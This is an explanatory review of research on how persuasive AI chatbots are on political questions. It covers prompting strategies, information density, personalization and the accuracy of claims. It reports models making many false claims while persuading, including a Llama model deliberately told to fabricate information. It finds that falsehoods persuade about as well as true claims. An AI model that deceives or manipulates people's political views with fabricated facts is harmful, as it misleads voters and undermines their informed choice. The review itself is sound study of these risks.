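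No one appears to have published an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a model for political persuasion and then measured its effect on real people's opinions. The best estimate of what persuasion post-training adds is therefore still the reward model's 2.3 pp for open models and 0.6 pp for commercial ones.

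## Does the amount of information explain the gains?

Greater scale, post-training and well-chosen prompts can all make an AI model more persuasive. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that all three work in much the same way, by getting the model to give people more information. The team measures this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. "Hospital waiting lists have doubled since 2019" would count, whether or not it's true, but "patients deserve better" wouldn't.

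If the amount of information explains the gains, researchers could roughly predict how persuasive a new model will be by counting the claims it makes. It would also matter a great deal whether those claims are true.

The evidence suggests that the amount of information explains only part of the gains. Models tend to be more persuasive when they make more claims, and models limited to human typing speed and message length lose their lead over human experts. But extra claims explain little of the persuasiveness the reward model added, and a prompt that asked for facts made two OpenAI models less persuasive.

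### Eight persuasion strategies

The *Science* experiments used eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a strategy. The table compares each of those seven with the basic prompt, first averaged over all the studies and then in Study 3, which tested the newest models.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Average effect compared with basic prompt (pp) | Same, Study 3 only (pp) | Claims per conversation, Study 3 |
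|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
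| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask about the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt was 2.29 percentage points (pp) more persuasive than the basic prompt (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), which the paper's abstract reports as a 27% gain. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies that researchers developed for human persuaders, did worse than no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these strategies may still work for people, since listeners may find a model's empathy less convincing than a person's.

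GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Prompts that produced more claims were mostly more persuasive, but there are exceptions. In Study 3, models given the norms prompt made nearly three times as many claims as those given the basic prompt but were slightly less persuasive. In the first set of conversations in Study 1, the debate prompt was slightly more persuasive than the information prompt despite producing fewer claims (5.7 versus 8.9), though the gap in persuasiveness is within the margin of error.

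### How strong is the link?

Across the prompts, each extra claim is associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between a prompt's number of claims and its persuasiveness is 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. In the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the correlation was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

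The interval is wide because there are only eight prompts, even though tens of thousands of conversations measure each one precisely. The interval for the slope is narrower, apparently because its calculation treats the 32 combinations of prompt and set of conversations as separate pieces of evidence. The same eight prompts appear in all four sets, so the slope is probably less certain than it looks.

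The team also estimated how much of the variation in persuasiveness information density explains when models, post-training and personalization differ as well as prompts. They first predicted the average number of claims for each combination. Then they checked how much this prediction helped to predict people's final opinions, and compared it with a prediction that could use everything about the combination. In effect, they calculated:

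share explained = improvement from knowing the claims ÷ improvement from knowing the whole combination

The amount of information explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions for all models, and 75% for models post-trained by their developers. These figures leave out differences between people in the same condition, which are much larger.

A link between the number of claims and persuasion across conditions doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, so they know that the information prompt made models more persuasive. But they didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and a prompt that changes that number changes other things too. In deep canvassing, for example, the model spends its first turns asking about someone's views, so it makes few claims and also has fewer turns left to argue. Either could explain deep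 canvassing's weak result.

The count could also be wrong if a confident, numerical style makes text seem to contain more claims than it does. To check this, the team replaced the count with participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". The correlation with persuasion rose to 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). This makes a counting error an unlikely explanation, but the new measure has its own problem, since people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

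### Do the numbers add up?

Another way to test the hypothesis is to multiply the number of claims each method adds by 0.30 pp and compare the result with the measured gain.

The number of claims explains the persuasion gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in Study 3 fairly well. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version made 17 more claims than the August 2024 version (27.8 compared with 10.9). That predicts a gap of 5.1 pp, and the actual gap was 5.0 pp. With the other prompts, the newer version made 6.5 more claims, which predicts a gap of 1.9 pp, but the actual gap was 3.3 pp.

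The amount of information explains little of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 2.32 pp of persuasion to the Llama models but only 1.15 claims, which would account for 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain. On the commercial models in Study 3, it added 0.80 pp and 0.32 claims, which would account for about 0.10 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues cite these results in support of the hypothesis because the reward model added more claims where it added more persuasion. That pattern fits the hypothesis, but most of the gain must have come from something else, such as choosing more relevant claims or wording them better.

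The number of claims doesn't explain the differences between companies' models very well either. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and had an effect of 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and had an effect of 15.5 pp.

The paper's main text gives no matching figures for model scale. Larger chat-tuned models may persuade better because they make more claims, but the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from prompts and post-training.

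### Slowing the models down

A more direct test came from the contests between AI and human experts. The elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote about 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether this explained the models' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in the second experiment to models with restricted speed and length.

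A restricted model waited an average of 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. Some models kept writing more words than the prompt specified and others wrote fewer, so the team changed the number every day to make up for past errors. The average length ended up close to the debaters'.

With the restriction, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). Unrestricted models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 pp, but restricted models only tied with them (a difference of 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted about 6.4 turns with the restriction and 6.5 without it, so people didn't end conversations early because the models were slower.

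Random assignment shows that the restriction as a whole made the models less persuasive. But it changed much more than the number of claims:

- **Length.** At these averages, a participant read roughly 350 words from a restricted model and 1,900 from an unrestricted one. The restricted models actually made more claims per word.
- **Pace.** A long reply that arrives instantly may give people less chance to think of counterarguments than a short one after a minute and a half.
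- **Impressions.** On 0–100 scales, ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. People also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, by between 6 and 7 points. They rated the restricted models 7.5 points more human.

The two ratings that fell most are about information, which fits the hypothesis. But people who found a conversation slow and thin might rate it lower on everything, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of fewer words or longer waits.

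When the team's statistical analysis included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. After adjusting for claims, AI and humans no longer differed significantly. But these are also correlations, and 13 averages is a small sample.

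The claims also seem to have diminishing returns. At 0.30 pp per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the models' persuasiveness by 7.5 pp, but it fell by 4.2 pp, or about 0.17 pp per claim. The newer analysis allows for this by using the logarithm of the number of claims, so that going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

The tie between the restricted models and the coached debaters is harder to explain. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The restricted models made 12 and were no more persuasive. If cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduces persuasion by 4.2 pp, then on a logarithmic scale cutting them from 12 to 4.6 should reduce it by another 3.6 pp. Either the debaters had some advantage besides the number of claims, or the restriction made the models less persuasive in ways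 unrelated to claims.

Among the human persuaders, too, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, an AI and society researcher at the University of Washington, said it was an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. The newer results suggest that facts may help humans as well, but that people can't type enough of them in the time available.

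Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, more claims might raise the chance of including the one argument that matters to a particular person, or a long list might look like a strong case. A cleaner experiment would keep length and speed the same and vary only the number of claims. For example, a model could argue the same case in 300 words with either 3 claims or 15.

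### The same prompt with newer models

Chen and colleagues gave half of the chatbots in their two US experiments the information prompt from the *Science* study and told the other half simply to persuade. Overall, the information prompt didn't make the chatbots more persuasive. In August 2025, the effect on the tuition proposal was 19.6 pp with the information prompt and 21.0 pp with the plain prompt, and the effect on the minimum wage was 13.9 pp and 13.3 pp, respectively. The November results were similar, with 15.8 pp for the information prompt and 18.4 pp for the plain prompt on tuition, and 14.0 pp and 13.7 pp on the minimum wage.

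These averages hide large differences between models. The effects in the table are shares of people who ended up on the chatbot's side.

| Model | Month (2025) | Plain prompt (pp) | Information prompt (pp) | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
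| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

GPT-5's effect fell by almost half with the information prompt. The published standard errors for November are large (4.0 pp for GPT-5 with the plain prompt and 2.9 pp with the information prompt), so that result alone leaves some room for chance. But GPT-4.1 also did clearly worse with the information prompt in August, with different participants, so OpenAI's models probably respond badly to this prompt in this setting. For the other three companies, five of the six differences are positive, but most are small compared with their margins of error.

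It's odd that OpenAI's models are the exception, because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o gained more from the information prompt than any other model in Study 3 of the *Science* experiments. GPT-4.1 came out only weeks after that version of GPT-4o.

### Why do the results conflict?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two teams disagree because they tested different models. That must be part of the reason, given how much the effect varies in their own data, but it doesn't explain how the models differ.

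It helps to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of claims:

effect of a prompt = (extra claims × effect of each claim) + effect of everything else the prompt changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information prompt adds 10 claims that each raise persuasion by 0.2 pp, but also stops a model from doing something that raises it by 5 pp. The prompt would then lower persuasion by 3 pp, even though every claim helped. The norms prompt in the *Science* experiments seems to have had this kind of effect. In Study 3, it added 7.6 claims, which at 0.30 pp each should have raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 pp, but the effect fell by 0.9 pp. Something else about the prompt apparently reduced it by about 3 pp.

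GPT-5 often used calls to action with the plain prompt. A prompt that tells it to concentrate on facts may lead it to use fewer of them, which could limit its persuasiveness. This explanation is plausible, but the link between calls to action and persuasion is only a correlation.

The choice of issues may also matter. Most Americans have heard arguments about the minimum wage before, whereas the *Science* experiments covered 707 positions, including many that participants had probably never thought about. New facts should be more persuasive when people know less about an issue. In the contests with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 pp among people with less knowledge of the issue and 5.4 pp among those with more. Familiarity with the issue could explain why the information prompt did so little overall in the US experiments, but not why it backfired for two models.

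Another possibility is that newer models already offer plenty of facts without being asked, so the information prompt has less to add. But Chen and colleagues found that the prompt still made the chatbots use more sources and numbers. Also, if a model had nothing to gain from the prompt, its persuasiveness should have stayed the same.

Their ratings of the transcripts are also evidence against the hypothesis. Conversations rated higher for explicit sources, evidence and numbers were not clearly more persuasive. Each extra point (out of 5) went with only 0.007 of a point more opinion change on the five-point opinion scale, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.026.

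This result could hide a real benefit of giving evidence, because sceptical people may ask for more of it, and the chatbot would then give more to people who are harder to persuade. The rating is also coarse, since a conversation with 15 statistics and one with 35 might both get a 5. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem of sceptical participants by comparing averages across randomly assigned prompts, but those prompts still changed several things at once.

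The US experiments show that telling a model to use facts isn't a reliable way to make it more persuasive. They don't show whether the claims themselves have an effect, because nobody counted them. If GPT-5 made more claims with the information prompt, as seems likely, then other features of its conversations mattered more than the number of claims.

### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also test how much facts matter by removing them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about election candidates in three countries and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They concluded that the models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

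Part of the evidence is a correlation. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies. But Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which barring the model from using facts and evidence made it less persuasive. Because the researchers imposed the ban, sceptical participants asking for evidence can't explain the result.

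Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may damage the model's performance in general. A model avoiding every fact may become vague, dodge direct questions or repeat itself, any of which would make it less convincing. A useful comparison would be a ban on something equally common but supposedly unimportant to persuasion, such as moral language. If that ban reduced persuasion just as much, the reduction would be due to the restriction itself rather than the loss of facts.

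The ban also compares some facts with none, while the information prompt compares many with some. The first few claims could matter a lot and the twentieth hardly at all. If so, both teams could be right, because a model without facts would do badly and a model that already uses them would gain little from using more.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), as evidence that providing information is a highly effective way to persuade. It found that conversations with a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But conspiracy theories are a favourable case for facts, because they make claims about what happened that evidence can directly contradict. Whether Britain should keep its monarchy depends much more on values, so statistics can't settle it.

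The link between information and persuasion may also hold only for opinions, because information-dense conversations have been less effective at getting people to take political action.

### More claims, more false claims

Information-heavy persuasion tends to be less accurate. In the *Science* experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim from 0 to 100, and claims above 50 counted as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims met that threshold, but the share was lower for the most persuasive models and prompts, as the table for Study 3 shows. The number of false claims is approximate because it is the number of claims multiplied by the share rated inaccurate.

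| Model and prompt | Claims | Rated accurate | False claims (approx.) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 2.9 | 90% | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information | 10.9 | 84% | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | 9.4 | 78% | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), information | 27.8 | 62% | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 | 10.5 |
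| GPT-4.5, information | 22.3 | 72% | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Grok-3, other prompts | 13.0 | 73% | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Grok-3, information | 35.3 | 45% | 19.4 | 11.8 |

The information prompt lowered accuracy for all four models, even though it included a request for high-quality facts. The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate than the older one, and the reward model reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that the team's statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

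Two human fact-checkers gave scores that had a correlation of 0.84 with the automatic ratings, but they checked only messages by the August 2024 GPT-4o, not the newer models' much denser conversations, where claims may be more obscure and harder to verify. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in Study 2 and 81% in Study 3, and the older GPT-4o's score rose by a similar amount, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies.

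### Do falsehoods persuade better?

Models might be more persuasive because they make things up, since an invented statistic can be tailored to suit the argument. Or false claims could be a by-product, because a model that tries to produce 30 facts in support of a position runs out of good ones and starts to include doubtful ones. The table fits both explanations, since both predict that persuasion and falsehood rise together.

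In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, to test whether lying would make it more persuasive. The model was 0.73 pp less persuasive than with the standard information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 pp, so the test would have missed all but a very large benefit from lying.

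Other results also support the by-product explanation. When the team compared all the conditions in each study, those with more false claims were not significantly more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. For example, with the information prompt, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 both made about 16 accurate claims per conversation. Grok-3 also made about 13 more false claims than GPT-4.5 and was 3.7 pp less persuasive, though the two models differ in many other ways.

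Accuracy and persuasion can also rise together. Among the chat-tuned models, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 pp with each tenfold increase in compute (2.3 to 7.8), from 40% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest in Study 1. The larger models were also more persuasive. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models 4.9 pp more accurate without making them less persuasive. A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain said that neither the *Science* paper nor the one by Lin and colleagues claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

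False claims may still be useful to a persuader. In the contests with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims alone. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Costello and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models can talk people into believing conspiracy theories as well as out of believing them.

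These results suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, but no better. Someone who wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need it to make false claims, but also has little reason to check its facts. Deleting the false claims would leave fewer claims in total, and the audience wouldn't be more persuaded because the remaining claims were true.

Telling a model to be truthful may not prevent inaccurate claims. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), suggest that imbalances in what the models "know" can produce such differences even when they are told to stick to the truth.

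## Does personalization add much?

Personalization means giving a model data about a person, such as their age, party or current opinion, so it can fit its arguments to them. Campaigns have long done something similar with adverts, a practice called microtargeting. Language models make this much cheaper because they can write a different message for every voter.

Two prominent results seem to disagree about how much personalization helps. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported that people had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing with their opponent after debating a GPT-4 that had personal data about them. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no more than 1 point with any method.

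Most of the disagreement arises because the figures compare different things. The 81.2% is the lead of GPT-4 with personal data over humans without it. When Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without the data, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best estimate is still that personalization helps a little, at least with the kinds of data researchers have tried.

### Debating GPT-4

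Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 US adults, who first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A computer then paired each person with an opponent and picked one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. It also randomly assigned the participant a side to argue, regardless of their own view. The debate lasted ten minutes, with time for an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

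Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, and the opponent either had the survey answers or didn't. The table shows the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, relative to the odds when two humans debated without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
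| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% therefore reflects both the switch from a human to GPT-4 and the addition of personal data. In the direct comparison, GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds with the data than without it, but the interval includes zero (−2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07).

The original article concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion (*Author Correction*, 2026). They attribute the uncertain result to small groups, with only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. The experiment is compatible with personal data giving a large benefit or none.

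The misreading has continued since the correction. In October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues cited the 81.2% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but did not mention that this persuader was human.

### From odds to percentage points

Suppose, as an invented starting point, that 40% of people who debated a human without personal data ended up agreeing with their opponent. The odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667. Multiplying them by the published odds ratios gives:

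- **GPT-4 without data:** 0.667 × 1.219 = 0.813, so the share is 0.813 ÷ 1.813 = 44.8%.
- **GPT-4 with data:** 0.667 × 1.812 = 1.208, so the share is 1.208 ÷ 2.208 = 54.7%.

The 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement corresponds to 14.7 percentage points (pp). Replacing the human with GPT-4 accounts for 4.8 pp of that, and giving GPT-4 personal data accounts for the other 9.9 pp. Based on the interval from the direct comparison, the effect of the data could be anywhere from −0.7 to 20.1 pp. If only 10% of people had agreed with the human opponent, the same odds ratios would mean that the data added 4.8 pp.

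Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis on the 1–5 scale, which is easier to compare with the *Science* results. In it, personalized GPT-4 shifted people 0.36 points further than humans did. The scale spans four points, so this equals about 9 pp on a 0–100 scale. But this is again a comparison with humans, who did badly. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, people tended to move away from their opponent's view, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes arguing for the other side.

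Personal data may also have been unusually useful in these debates. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, which ruled out the long, fact-filled replies that worked well in the *Science* experiments. When a reply has room for only one argument, choosing one that suits the listener may matter more.

### Three ways to personalize a model

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

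- **Data in the prompt (Study 1).** The model received the person's opinion score and the explanation they had written for it.
- **Supervised fine-tuning on personalized data (Study 2).** In about half of the training conversations, the model also saw the person's opinion and explanation, plus nine other details: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion, and how important they found the issue. It could learn from these how to argue with different kinds of people.
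- **A personalized reward model (Studies 2 and 3).** The model that scored draft replies learned from the same data. For a random half of participants, it could also use their details when choosing what they would see.

Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 pp, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the benefit is probably real, though small. This average combines separate comparisons of conversations with and without personalization for each study, type of model and type of post-training, giving more weight to the more precise results. The average condition in these experiments had a persuasive effect of 9.4 pp, which personalization would raise by about 5%. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalization did.

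This doesn't contradict the direct comparison by Salvi and colleagues, which is too imprecise to rule out such a small benefit. Their estimate is based on 300 debates, and the *Science* estimate on tens of thousands of conversations.

Before the *Science* results, Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested in their paper on single messages that personalization might help more in conversation than in static messages.

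### The wrong message or a generic one?

Earlier experiments also disagreed, and again much depends on what tailored messages are compared with. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared them with two alternatives. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages for 8,587 US participants as they took the survey. Some participants read a generic message, others read one tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as religion, occupation and party, and a third group read one tailored to attributes they didn't have. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

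| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to own attributes | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did 1.7 pp better than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 pp worse than generic ones. Neither difference is statistically significant overall, but both are on NATO. Researchers who compared only correctly and wrongly tailored messages would have concluded that microtargeting works on that issue, even though a campaign would have done better by sending everyone the generic message.

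Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons tailoring didn't help. The same argument for a policy may work best for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or write for a stereotype of it that actual members find off-putting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), however, they say they expect other experiments to find advantages from personalization, and repeat that their result may be a lower bound.

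### Experiments that found benefits

The most positive results come from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In seven experiments with 1,788 people, OpenAI models wrote messages for particular personalities, moral values or motivations. For example, one iPhone advert was for people who are "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for people who are "reserved and quiet". Participants rated the adverts and took a personality test. Of the 33 effects the team examined, 20 were significant, with participants preferring messages that matched their own personality, values or motivations.

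Most of these comparisons set messages that fitted the person against messages that fitted someone else, so Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a good fit helps or a bad fit hurts. Only their last experiment compared personalized adverts with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people based on each person's most distinctive trait, measured months earlier. People who saw the personalized advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more than those who saw the generic one, though the interval only just excludes zero. For Nike trainers, neither the ratings nor the price people would pay differed significantly. The researchers think a trip offers more to personalize than a shoe, since an advert can stress nightlife for one person and art for another.

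*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political adverts on British participants. GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote real Facebook adverts for people either high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. About 800 people rated the GPT-3 adverts for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and about 800 others rated the ChatGPT adverts. With each standard deviation of mismatch between the person and the advert, the rating fell by 0.03 points for ChatGPT and by a statistically insignificant 0.01 points for GPT-3.

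A difference of 0.03 is less than 1% of the scale's range. Simchon and colleagues argue that it could still matter in a close election, and estimate that better matching would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But "persuade" here means that someone rates an advert above the middle of the scale for persuasiveness, not that they change their mind. To justify using ratings, the paper cites a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that leaves most of the variation unexplained.

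### Comparing the experiments

A fairer test of microtargeting compares tailored messages with generic ones and measures changes in political opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments in the US, one on immigration and one on controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. For the tailored messages, it received their age, religion, income, occupation, city, party and several other details, with instructions not to mention them. All the persuasive messages and conversations moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and tailoring had no clear advantage.

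Just over 300 people read each kind of message on each issue. Argyle and colleagues say they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so they would probably have missed a benefit as small as 0.43 pp.

The researchers also compared the generic and tailored messages using software that maps similar texts close together. The two kinds of message formed separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped when the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its main argument. GPT-4 had apparently adapted the presentation to each person but kept much the same argument. That could explain why tailoring didn't help, if people need a different reason rather than different wording.

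| Study | Participants | Personalized messages compared with | Topics and outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Mostly messages for other personalities or values | Products, exercise and climate; ratings and willingness to pay | Benefit in 20 of 33 tests |
| Simchon and colleagues | About 1,600 in the AI experiments | Adverts that fitted the person less well | UK political adverts; ratings | Small benefit with ChatGPT |
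| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Generic or wrongly tailored messages | Four US issues; opinion | No benefit over generic |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Generic messages | Immigration and schools; opinion | No clear benefit |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Humans, or GPT-4 without data | 30 US topics; agreement after a debate | 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without data, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Conversations without personalization | 707 UK issues; opinion | +0.43 pp |

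Personalization has the clearest benefits when studies compare it with a badly fitting message and measure ratings, but these shrink or disappear when studies compare it with a good generic message and measure political opinions. Some of this difference may come from the personal data used for tailoring. Matz and Simchon tailored messages mainly to personality and values, while the experiments that found little benefit used mostly demographics and political views. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person doesn't care about that trait. For example, a 50-year-old who never thinks about their age has no reason to prefer an argument written for 50-year-olds. Researchers could test whether the type of data matters by tailoring political messages to personality, comparing them with generic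 messages, and measuring opinions instead of ratings.

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues also show why personalized messages need to be compared with generic ones. According to Yazan and colleagues, the chatbots in the first three experiments all had information about participants' political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group without personalization, and the difference wasn't significant.

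### What the small estimates leave untested

In the *Science* experiments, a model without personal data could still tailor its arguments to what the person typed. Someone who opposes the net zero target because of heating bills will probably mention them in the first few turns, and the model can then respond to that worry. In Study 1, the extra data were the person's opinion and their reasons for it, which is much of what they would have told the model anyway. The 0.43 pp therefore measures the value of knowing some things in advance, not the total value of fitting arguments to a person.

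That total could be considerably larger, because conversations beat static messages by 3 to 3.6 percentage points, and part of that lead may come from adapting to the person. Researchers could measure that part by giving people long articles of equal length, some responding to the reader's own stated reasons and others written for a general audience.

Static messages partly test whether personal data adds little in conversation only because the model already adapts to what people say. The model can't adapt this way in a static message, so personal data should help more there if that explanation is right. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found a clear benefit, but both teams supplied mainly background details rather than people's own reasons for their views.

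The personal data were also limited compared with what a chatbot can learn over months of use. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 pp (p = 0.20). At that rate, nine attributes instead of one would add about 1 pp, but the margin of error allows anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 2.6 pp. Even a precise estimate would reveal little about the effect of long-term use, because attributes listed on a form are a different kind of information from the worries, plans and arguments someone shares over a year.

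A model also has to use the extra information well. Matz and colleagues originally wanted ChatGPT to write for a person's whole personality, but it wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, so they targeted one trait at a time instead. They used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Newer models and chatbots with memory

One experiment with a newer model found that tailoring could backfire. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to set a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants read an expert recommendation and then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

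The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailoring or warmth made it less persuasive, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. The tailored version announced that it would explain things based on the person's background, which may have seemed forced. Both Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, had told their models not to do this. The experiment tailored only the explanations, so it doesn't show what happens when a model chooses different arguments for different people.

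Other research has begun to test chatbot memory. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of each person's answers to a long survey about their life and personality, and the third group's had neither. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice. But the researchers didn't try to change anyone's political opinions, and they designed the study to detect moderate effects, much larger than a 0.43 pp shift in opinion.

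Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to earlier chats didn't make a chatbot more likeable or engaging, but did make people more inclined to see it as a friend rather than a tool. People may give more weight to a friend's political arguments than a stranger's, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuaders that adapt to physiological data, cites experiments in which a chatbot's conversational style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their decisions. To find out whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive, researchers could let people use one for several months, then have it argue about a political issue with its memory switched on for a random half of them.

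## Do the gains extend to behaviour and lasting change?

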